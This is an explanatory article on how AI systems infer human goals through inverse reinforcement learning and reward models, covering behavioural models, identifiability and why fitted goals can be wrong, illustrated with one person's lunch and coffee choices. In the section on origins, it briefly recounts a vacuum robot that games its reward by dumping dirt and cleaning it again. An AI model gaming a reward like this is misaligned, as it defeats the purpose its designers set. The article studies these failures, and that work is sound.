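# How AI systems infer goals from human behaviour, and why the inferred goals can be wrong

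## What it means to learn a person's goals from behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI system to acquire human goals from evidence, instead of having programmers write them in by hand. One source of evidence is behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system records what people do, fits a model to the record and infers the goal that best explains it. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

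Suppose Alice buys a coffee most mornings, and a system on her phone records where. There is a café on the corner near her home, but she usually walks to a bakery several streets away. The system should use this record to order coffee for her when she travels to cities where it has never seen her choose. To do that, it has to work out why she goes to the bakery. The reason could be the price, the coffee, the quiet or the walk, and in another city no single place may offer all of these. In this example, the system is the learner, and Alice is the person whose behaviour it models.

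A state is the situation Alice is in when she chooses, including where she is, what time it is and which places are open. An action is something she can do there, such as turning left towards the bakery. Her policy specifies what she does in each state, or how likely she is to take each action. It can be a table of her habits that doesn't include her reasons for them.

The reward function formally represents a person's goal, including the reasons for their choices. Alice's might give a high number to cheap coffee and subtract a little for every minute she walks. Price and walking time are then features, the properties of a situation from which the learner builds the reward function. Some features are measured directly, while others are computed by a neural network. Once the features are fixed, the learner looks for the weights on them that, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026)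 describes it, best explain what the person did.

Alice also has a world model, an internal picture of what exists and how it behaves. She can only act on this picture, so if she wrongly believes that the bakery has shut, she will stay away even though she likes it.

To infer Alice's goal from her walks, the learner needs an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their policy. This assumption is called the behavioural model. In the simplest model, Alice always takes the best action available. In a less strict one, she usually takes it but sometimes slips at random. Both are crude accounts of human psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology,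 and that most algorithms instead assume some form of noisy optimality.

Misspecification occurs when the truth is not among the possibilities the learner considers. Suppose the learner's candidate goals involve only price and distance, but Alice goes to the bakery because it is quiet. No weighting of price and distance correctly describes her goal. The fitting procedure will still return whichever wrong goal best predicts her walks, and a longer record may only raise the learner's confidence in it.

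### Copying the behaviour or recovering the goal

The learner could copy Alice instead of inferring her goal. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses her record to train a model to output her action given her state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner can copy a policy without assuming that the person's actions are optimal, so copying, unlike inferring a goal, needs no theory of how goals turn into actions.

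One advantage of inferring a person's goals, rather than copying their actions, is that the goals can still apply in new situations. "Turn left at the corner" is useless in a new city such as Lisbon, but a reward function that favours quiet and low prices can still rank the cafés there. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the general point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and at worst needs extending to cover new states. The learner may also have a different set of actions from the person, as when Alice walks and the phone places orders. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, give the example of human driving in the 1930s, which would be hard to turn into instructions for a self-driving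 car even though the task is much the same.

Since the 1980s, economists have used preferences inferred from behaviour to predict what people would do under new conditions. This field, dynamic discrete choice, is the other half of Rawat and Rust's survey. One of the survey's examples is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. There is therefore little record of how Danes would buy cars under a low tax, so a model could not learn this by copying past behaviour. In 2022, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. This prediction could be wrong if the estimated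 preferences are wrong.

For a more direct comparison between copying behaviour and inferring its goal, Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An ant trained to match the demonstrated behaviour failed completely. The damaged ant learned a new, crawling gait when it was given a reward function that Fu's team had extracted in a form designed to survive such changes. The design mattered because a reward function can fit the demonstrations and still fail when the body or environment changes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a learner can infer a reward function that transfers to any new environment if it has watched at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. A learner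 that has seen Alice only in her own neighbourhood does not meet that requirement.

Copying can also go wrong in the environment where the behaviour was recorded. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) restates a 2011 theorem about a copied policy that makes mistakes at some small rate on the states in the demonstrations. The best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over a task grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound. This is because one wrong turn puts the system on a street where Alice never walked, and more wrong turns follow because the record gives no guidance there. The bound grows only in proportion to length if the system can practise in the real environment and learn the right action wherever it ends up, but Alice must then be available to provide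 that action. A system with her goal and a map could plan a new route from the wrong street without her help.

A system that learns a person's goal, rather than copying their behaviour, can also do better than the person. In chess, where the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), systems that pursue it by playing against themselves have passed the best human players. Suppose Alice overpays for coffee because she has never noticed a cheaper place round the corner. A system that copies her will overpay too, but one that has worked out that she wants cheap coffee can send her to the cheaper place. To work that out, it had to treat her overpaying as an oversight rather than a preference for the more expensive place, though her purchases look the same in either case. To improve on a person, a learner must count some of what the person does as a mistake, and its behavioural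 model determines what counts as one.

A learner that only has to copy a person's behaviour does not need to infer their true goal. Suppose the bakery is both the cheapest and the quietest place near Alice's home, and she goes there for the quiet. A learner that infers she wants low prices will still predict her mornings well, which is enough to forecast the bakery's queue. But when Alice travels to a city where the cheapest coffee comes from a crowded station kiosk, the learner will send her there even though she wants quiet.

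Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies that collect the same amount of every feature earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as Alice by matching her totals of quiet, cheapness and walking, without knowing which of them she cares about. In the city with the kiosk, it may be unable to match all of those totals at once, and would then need to know the weights to choose a policy.

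Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. Whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's own matters a great deal when the purpose is to find out what someone wants, but it doesn't fundamentally matter when the purpose is imitation, as long as the preferences help with the imitation. The purpose of a system that acts on Alice's behalf in unfamiliar places is to find out what she wants, whatever its training objective.

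### What Alice does, what the model ascribes to her, and what she wants

The kiosk goes wrong because "Alice's goal" can mean either the goal that the fitted model ascribes to her, here a low price, or what she actually wants, which is quiet. Both differ from her behaviour, which is walking to the bakery on a series of mornings. The learner observes that behaviour and computes the ascribed goal, but it has no record of what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans write that human values "are never directly observed."

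Learning goals from behaviour differs from most machine learning because the result usually can't be checked directly. If a system labels photographs of birds, someone can check its labels against the birds. Researchers usually check a fitted reward function by testing how well it predicts further behaviour. Rawat and Rust report, for instance, that a 2008 model of taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in data held back from the fitting. That score compares predicted routes with actual routes, but nobody had data on the drivers' real reasons to compare with the reasons in the model.

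The same applies to what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of the method, in which Google researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The fitted function reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The trips were recorded, but any weight on scenery is attributed to the travellers, perhaps accurately. This difference may never matter for route planning on familiar roads.

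Asking Alice what she wants helps, but her answer is also behaviour, and the learner needs a model of how her answers relate to what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that people are prone to misstate their objectives, citing King Midas. Even recording plain behaviour involves some interpretation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Software that sorts video into actions will either count the blow as an action that reveals something about the pilot's values or leave it out, before any inference about goals begins.

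Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot could learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but that nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. They propose giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward. The human's reward function is initially unknown to the robot, which learns it gradually. In Alice's case, the inferred goal is therefore a belief about what she wants, which the system uses to act on her behalf. If the belief is false, the system will pursue a goal she does not have, to her detriment.

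### Where the approach came from

The earliest founding work of the field that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list is Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). The standard reference is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell defined the problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that behave successfully in a particular domain. They also recognised the central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among them.

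Russell later connected inverse reinforcement learning to safety, which neither of those uses was about. The worry behind this is that goals written by hand go wrong in ways their authors do not foresee. In a textbook example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) offered "three simple ideas" as an alternative: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and the best source of information about them is human behaviour. He named inverse reinforcement learning as the way to extract that information. The ideas became the three principles of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and his version in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls behaviour the "ultimate"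 source of information about human preferences instead of the "best" one. Steinhardt and Evans, who think the approach is promising on the whole, say it is meant to lead to artificial agents far more powerful than any human alive, acting on values that they have inferred.

Developers already widely use a version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Sun and van der Schaar call this a standard paradigm for language models and classify it as inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers an underlying objective from human choices. They say developers prefer comparisons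 to demonstrations because most people can choose the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the reward as an unobserved quantity that the developer must infer from the comparisons, usually with a simple behavioural model in which the chance of an annotator preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. A book of the same name, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that the technique dominated interest in the later stages of language-model training in early 2023 but is now one of several components, alongside training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

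An example from Liu and colleagues shows how little information a single comparison contains. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, warned that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. They may have liked it because it was right, because it was careful, or because it was longer and sounded more obliging. The label is the same in each case, and the reward model has to learn to score new answers from labels like it.

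## How a fitted model turns recorded choices into a reward function

Suppose Alice's phone has recorded twelve trips to buy lunch, nine to a fast-food place and three to a bakery. Before a learner can turn this record into a reward function, its programmers choose a class of candidate reward functions and a behavioural model. For each candidate, the learner uses the model to compute the policy Alice would follow if that candidate were her goal, then scores the candidate by how probable that policy makes the trips she took. It keeps the candidate with the best score, or weighs all of them, and passes the result to a system that acts for Alice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this inference as inverting the behavioural model.

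### From a candidate goal to predicted behaviour

For the twelve lunches, a candidate can be two numbers, one for eating at the fast-food place and one for eating at the bakery. Larger problems need a more compact description, usually a weighted sum of features, where each setting of the weights is one candidate. A neural network can replace the weighted sum so that programmers don't have to list the features, but this introduces other problems.

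Most behaviour comes in sequences, so an action's immediate reward often doesn't explain why someone took it. Turning left at the corner gives Alice no immediate reward, but it leads to the bakery. The standard method therefore adds up future rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If lunch at the bakery is worth 10 and comes two steps after the turn, and γ is 0.9, the turn is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The value of an action, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward expected afterwards. When a choice has no later consequences, as with the lunches here, its value is its reward.

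To compute these values, the learner needs γ and the transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action leads to each next state. It also has to solve for all the states together, because the value of being on one street depends on the values of the streets Alice can reach from it.

The behavioural model then turns values into a policy. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability that Alice takes action a in state s is

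P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in that state, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably Alice picks the better action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always taking the best action. Between these extremes, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. When β is 1, an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth 2 more is about 7.4 times as likely.

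This formula has more than one justification, and each explains Alice's three bakery lunches differently. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for good enough, coming on average within some margin of the best available reward. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. On this account, if Alice prefers fast food, her bakery lunches are lapses.

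Economists reach the same formula without assuming any lapses. In their dynamic discrete choice model, Alice always takes the best action, but only she can see part of her reward, such as a craving for pastry. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden parts vary independently according to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula as far as an observer can tell. The twelve lunches fit both accounts equally well, but how a system should help Alice depends on which is true. If the bakery lunches were lapses, it should order fast food every day, but if they were responses to something the phone couldn't detect, it should let her choose.

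### Scoring the candidates

Once the learner has a policy for each candidate, it multiplies together the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. This product is the likelihood. If a candidate's policy chooses fast food with probability p on every trip, the likelihood of Alice's record is p⁹ × (1 − p)³. If the candidate makes her indifferent, p = 0.5 and the likelihood is about 0.00024. It is about 0.00117 at p = 0.75, nearly five times as high, and about 0.00039 at p = 0.9. The likelihood is highest at exactly p = 0.75, the share of trips on which she chose fast food.

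Maximum likelihood keeps the candidate at the peak. To get from 0.75 to a statement about rewards, the learner divides the Boltzmann probability of fast food by that of the bakery. The denominators cancel, leaving exp(β × the difference in reward). This has to equal 9/3, so

β × [r(fast food) − r(bakery)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The result is positive, so the fitted reward is higher for fast food. But the fit determines only the product of β and the difference in reward. If β is 1.1, the difference is 1, and if β is 0.11, the difference is 10. Alice may be a fairly consistent chooser with a mild preference or an erratic one with a strong preference, and her lunches would look the same. The fit also doesn't determine the absolute level of the rewards, since adding 100 to both leaves the difference unchanged.

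Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the wrong β infers Alice's reward function multiplied by a positive constant. This doesn't change which policies are better than others, so not knowing β doesn't matter as long as a system deals only with Alice's own goals. It starts to matter when the system weighs her preference against someone else's. The system might then favour whichever person it wrongly took to be careless, because it would overestimate the strength of that person's preference.

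Twelve trips also give only an imprecise estimate. A rough 95% interval for the product runs from −0.2 to 2.4, which includes zero, the value for indifference. With 120 trips in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.7 and 1.5. However many trips the learner observed, it could not separate β from the difference in reward. If it was wrong about what Alice believed or which places she could go to, the same trips could even be evidence of the opposite preference.

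Instead of keeping one candidate, a learner can weigh them all with Bayes' rule:

P(r | record) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

P(r) is the prior, the probability the learner gives reward function r before seeing any behaviour. The remaining factors are the action probabilities that make up the likelihood, and the symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the learner starts with three candidates, for which p is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and considers them equally probable. After the twelve lunches, their probabilities are about 14%, 65% and 21%. If the learner also considered a candidate that favours the bakery by the same margin of ln 3, the record would be 729 times less probable under that candidate than under the best one.

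Jeon and colleagues note that the full calculation is often impractical because the rescaling involves every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, drew random samples from the posterior, the distribution that results from the update. Other researchers use maximum likelihood instead.

When two candidate reward functions predict the same policy, the prior's influence never fades. Every new observation multiplies their probabilities by the same amount, so the ratio between them stays where the prior set it. Leaving out an explicit prior doesn't avoid the problem, since the learner still needs some way to choose between the two. Rawat and Rust report that one rule of thumb proposed by Ng and Russell in 2000 gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero almost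 everywhere. Using that rule therefore implicitly assumes that people care about few things.

The method also affects what the acting system receives. With maximum likelihood, it receives one reward function that favours fast food and searches for the policy that gets the most reward under it. With Bayes' rule, it can receive the whole posterior, including the 14% chance that Alice is indifferent, and use that to judge how much a wrong guess might harm her.

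### Fitting longer sequences

The lunch calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. Sequences of choices are harder because each candidate reward function implies different action values, so the learner has to solve a new planning problem for each candidate. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from the 1980s, does this with two loops. The outer loop adjusts the candidate to raise the likelihood, and the inner loop solves for the action values that the adjusted candidate implies.

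The inner loop soon becomes slow as the number of states grows. Rawat and Rust explain that the work in each step of the standard fast method grows with the cube of the number of states, so twice as many states take about eight times as long. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities used to describe them. Six quantities with ten levels each make a million states. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid much of this work. They first estimated from the record how often people took each action in each state, then used those frequencies to calculate the values without solving the planning problem again for every candidate. Their method loses some precision because the frequencies are themselves estimates.

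Machine learning researchers arrived at nearly the same mathematics from another direction. Maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, starts from the idea behind Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, that a policy should collect the same amount of every feature as the person does. Many policies usually meet this condition. Ziebart's method picks the most random of them, on the grounds that any other choice would build in a regularity that the data don't support. The policy it picks is also the one that maximises the expected value of

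Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ))]

Here t counts the steps, R is the reward and H(π(sₜ)) is the entropy of the policy π in state sₜ. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is zero if Alice always does the same thing in that state and highest if she is equally likely to take any action. The weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward.

The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form, with 1/α in place of β, but its action values are different. The ordinary Boltzmann model allows for Alice slipping today, but calculates the value of today's action as if she will act perfectly from tomorrow on. The maximum entropy model also includes randomness in her later choices when calculating that value. Skalse and Abate illustrate why this might be realistic with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who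 never missed a connection would take the faster route, but someone who sometimes does may prefer the direct train.

To fit this model, the learner starts with arbitrary weights on the features and computes the policy they imply. It raises the weight on quiet if Alice's record contains more quiet than the policy collects, and lowers it if the record contains less. It repeats this for every feature until the policy's totals match Alice's. Rawat and Rust show that the procedure finds the same weights as maximum likelihood, and that the model is nearly identical to dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel-distributed hidden rewards. The derivation starts from the requirement that the policy match her behaviour, and the weights follow from that requirement.

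### Comparisons, corrections and other choices

The Boltzmann formula also applies to behaviour very different from walking to lunch. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. To learn from a choice, a learner needs to know what the options were and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. It can then apply the formula to the rewards of those behaviours and update its beliefs about the reward function as before.

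A comparison is the simplest case. An annotator sees two answers and picks one, so the sum in the Boltzmann formula has just two terms:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(β r₁) / [exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))]

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, the usual behavioural model for training the reward models behind chatbots. Alice's lunches follow the same rule, since each was a choice between two places. If annotators preferred one answer to another in 9 of 12 comparisons, the estimate of β times the difference in reward would again be ln 3, and the comparisons still couldn't separate the two.

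In a demonstration, the person implicitly chooses from all the courses of action they could have taken. When someone corrects a robot by pushing its arm as it moves, the options are all the pushes they could have given. Each push stands for the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the point where the push would move the arm. Switching a robot off is a choice between having it stop where it is and letting it continue on its planned path. The learner can conclude that the person probably preferred it to stop.

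How much a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it, where the unknown reward function depends on avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. A person compares two paths to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug to the one that crosses it. The learner can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about how much the goal matters, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of the preferred path would have been more informative, because the person could have demonstrated a path that never reaches the goal but didn't. To use this extra information, the learner has to guess which paths the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that guesses wrongly may infer a worse reward function.

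### What stays open when the behavioural model is right

Even if Alice chooses according to the Boltzmann formula and the learner has an endless record of what she does in every state, several reward functions fit perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner knows β, two reward functions predict the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by redistribution of reward over next states, or by both. If it doesn't know β, they can also differ by positive scaling, as in the lunch example. The same holds for maximum causal entropy, with α in place of β.

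Skalse and Abate also prove that these three changes are the only ones that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged in a given environment. Any reward function that fits Alice's behaviour perfectly therefore ranks every policy in her neighbourhood as her own does, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless for a system that stays there.

This result depends on Alice's inconsistency. If she always took the best action, she would have gone to the fast-food place all twelve times, and the learner could conclude only that she liked it at least as much as the bakery. Even a reward function that gave both places zero would fit those choices. Skalse and Abate show that, outside the very smallest problems, knowing all of someone's best actions is not generally enough to rank the policies that are worse than the best. A learner can measure how much Alice prefers one thing to another because she sometimes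 chooses the worse one, and does so less often when the difference in reward is larger. This works only if her departures from the best action follow the assumed pattern.

It is easy to see why positive scaling leaves the ranking alone. Doubling every reward doubles the total that each policy earns. Potential shaping is less obvious. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, called the state's potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

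R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the market square has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Alice then gets a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the square and loses 10 for leaving it. If she leaves one step later, that loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the bonus. If she stays longer, she loses 1 for each extra step, but the total is still zero. In general, potential shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount, which depends only on where Alice starts, so her choices would not reveal whether her reward function included it.

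The cancellation depends on γ. If a system receives the reward function with the bonus but plans with a discount factor of 0.5, it still counts 9 for entering the square, but leaving one step later now subtracts only 5. Each visit therefore adds a net 4, and the system will send Alice on detours through the square. With a discount factor of 0.99, each visit subtracts a net 0.9, and the system will steer her away from it. The size of the error is the potential multiplied by the difference between the system's discount factor and the one used in the bonus. Because the potential can be any size, even a tiny difference can produce a large error.

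Redistribution over next states applies to actions with uncertain results. Suppose the bakery is open on 80% of Alice's visits. One reward function gives her 10 for finding it open and 0 for finding it shut. Another gives her 5 for open and 20 for shut. Both average 8 per visit, so under both she prefers walking to the bakery over eating at home, which is worth 7. The two functions predict the same behaviour, even though under the second Alice would rather find the bakery shut.

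In a city where the bakery never shuts, a visit is worth 10 under the first reward function and 5 under the second, so a system using the second would keep Alice at home. Where the bakery is shut half the time, a visit is worth 5 under the first and 12.5 under the second, so the same system would send her to the bakery when she should eat at home. The learner cannot tell which reward function is hers from the record of her own neighbourhood, because the odds of finding the bakery open never varied there.

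Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. After any change to the transition probabilities, even a small one in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly will come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite ways in the new environment. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, provided that Alice's actions affect what happens next. These are worst-case results, and a learner might happen to pick a reward function that transfers well, but a perfect fit in the old environment doesn't guarantee it.

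Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that fits a person's behaviour perfectly without identifying her goal. It sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes that action in that state. For the lunches, this gives ln 0.75 for fast food and ln 0.25 for the bakery, which again differ by 1.10. In a longer sequence, it rewards Alice's left turn at the corner itself, and that reward already includes the value of everything the turn leads to. Under the maximum entropy model, this reward function reproduces her behaviour exactly. But if the bakery moved to the other end of the street, a system with this reward function would keep turning left.

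Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward function or by collecting different data. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution by itself becomes impossible if the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, not on the result. Shaping remains possible, however, and the assumption helps only if the person's true reward function has this form. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, who set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and measured the other rewards against it. If the fixed value is wrong, the model will still fit the choices perfectly, but the other rewards will also be wrong, and its predictions under new conditions may be too. Observing the same person in sufficiently different environments is safer because it adds evidence instead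 of an assumption, but the person has to keep the same goal throughout.

All of these results assume that the learner knows how Alice's goals lead to her actions. If the learner has to work that out from the same behaviour, far more reward functions will fit.

### What the fit assumes about the person

For the fitted reward function to match Alice's own, apart from the ambiguities just described, all of the following have to be true:

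- Her goal has the form of a reward function.
- That reward function is in the class of candidates.
- The learner has access to the features that her reward function depends on.
- The learner knows what she believes and which options she has.
- Her errors follow the pattern in the behavioural model.
- Her goal stays the same for as long as the record runs.

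## Why perfect prediction of behaviour does not settle the goal

Observing Alice for longer may not be enough for a learner to find out how she makes mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2015) considered a learner with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano regarded this "easy" problem as wide open, and thought it would still be very tough even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

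Alice's table would list what she would do in any situation, even in cities she has never visited, and how she would answer any question. The learner could look up that she would buy fast food at noon on a wet Tuesday, say afterwards that she regretted it, and buy it again on Wednesday. Its predictions about her would never be wrong, but the table would not show which of her actions or statements were mistakes.

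Machine learning researchers normally treat a more accurate model as a better one. Christiano points out that for goal inference this standard leads only to imitation, because a perfectly accurate model of Alice reproduces her mistakes as well. He calls the model of those mistakes "the main affair" because it determines what a system should do differently from her. A system that models the fast food as a lapse will order from the bakery, while one that models her regret as something she says to sound sensible will order fast food. Both systems predict the same purchases and the same words.

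Christiano doubted that anyone could easily write down a model of how human decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals. Those decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and describing the departures may be as hard as describing all of human behaviour. A principled answer to the question of what the brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what a person wants when choosing lunch. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour anyway, and he was concerned with the problems this progress would leave unsolved.

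### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this difficulty a mathematical form. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p covers everything that determines how an agent's goals become actions, including skill, forgetfulness and bias. Boltzmann rationality is one possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy π perfectly, knows how the environment works, and has to find p and the reward function R. They call a planner and a reward function compatible with the policy if together they produce it.

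"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. Without an assumption about the planner, then, a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

This ambiguity is worse than scaling and shaping, which leave the ranking of policies in her own neighbourhood intact. Watching her in more places won't necessarily help either, since a planner can have the right output stored for every place. Armstrong and Mindermann also put the point in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function, the learner has to average over planners:

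P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners and cannot be computed without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. A programmer supplies P(p) by choosing a behavioural model.

Suppose Alice's policy is to pick the bakery when she orders lunch from her desk in the morning, and the fast-food place when she goes out at noon without having ordered. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that are compatible with any policy, including Alice's.

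| Planner | Reward function | What a system would do with this reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs Alice's two choices whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since no lunch is better than another |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the bakery in the morning and fast food at noon, 0 for the alternatives | Keep both choices as they are |
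| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the bakery in the morning and fast food at noon, 0 for the alternatives | Reverse both choices |

Three different accounts of what a woman wants can all predict her lunches perfectly. In the first, she wants nothing. In the second, she always chooses what she wants most, and in the third, she always chooses what she likes least.

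A friend of Alice's would dismiss these pairs and consider others. Perhaps she wants the bakery lunch but gives in to the smell of frying at noon. Perhaps she prefers fast food but orders from the bakery in the morning because her colleagues can see her screen. These explanations also fit both choices, but they lead to different lunch recommendations. The theorem gives the learner no more reason to adopt either of them than a degenerate pair.

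### How much a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner that can't identify Alice's goal also can't find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every goal she could have. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents that receive false reward signals. The theorem is about regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. If every reward function remains possible, for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

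The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a system orders ten lunches for Alice. Under one reward function, each bakery lunch is worth 1 and each fast-food lunch 0, and the mirror image swaps these values. If the system always orders from the bakery, its regret is 0 under the first function and 10 under the mirror image. If it alternates, its regret is 5 under both. Whatever it orders, the two regrets add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5, half the worst possible regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, where no policy does better than switching back and forth, which loses half the attainable value.

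Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, since they placed no limit on how far the observed signal could depart from the truth. The bound also describes the worst case without measuring how likely it is. If a learner assigns a very low probability to Alice hating everything she chooses, its expected loss is much smaller. But that probability can't come from her behaviour, which fits both possibilities equally well.

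### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help a learner find the right pair among the compatible ones. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

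Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A program that describes a compatible pair can output the policy with one more short instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because they add only something like "ignore the reward" or "score 1 for whatever the policy does". Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds little length. So for any sensible account of Alice, there is another of similar length that gives her the opposite goal.

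Both results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair took millions of symbols. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions they need, such as reversing both signs, lengthen a program by at most some intuitively low constant c. With this definition, the proofs take a few lines. Ordinary programming languages plausibly meet it, because a short loop can find the action with the highest reward. But researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

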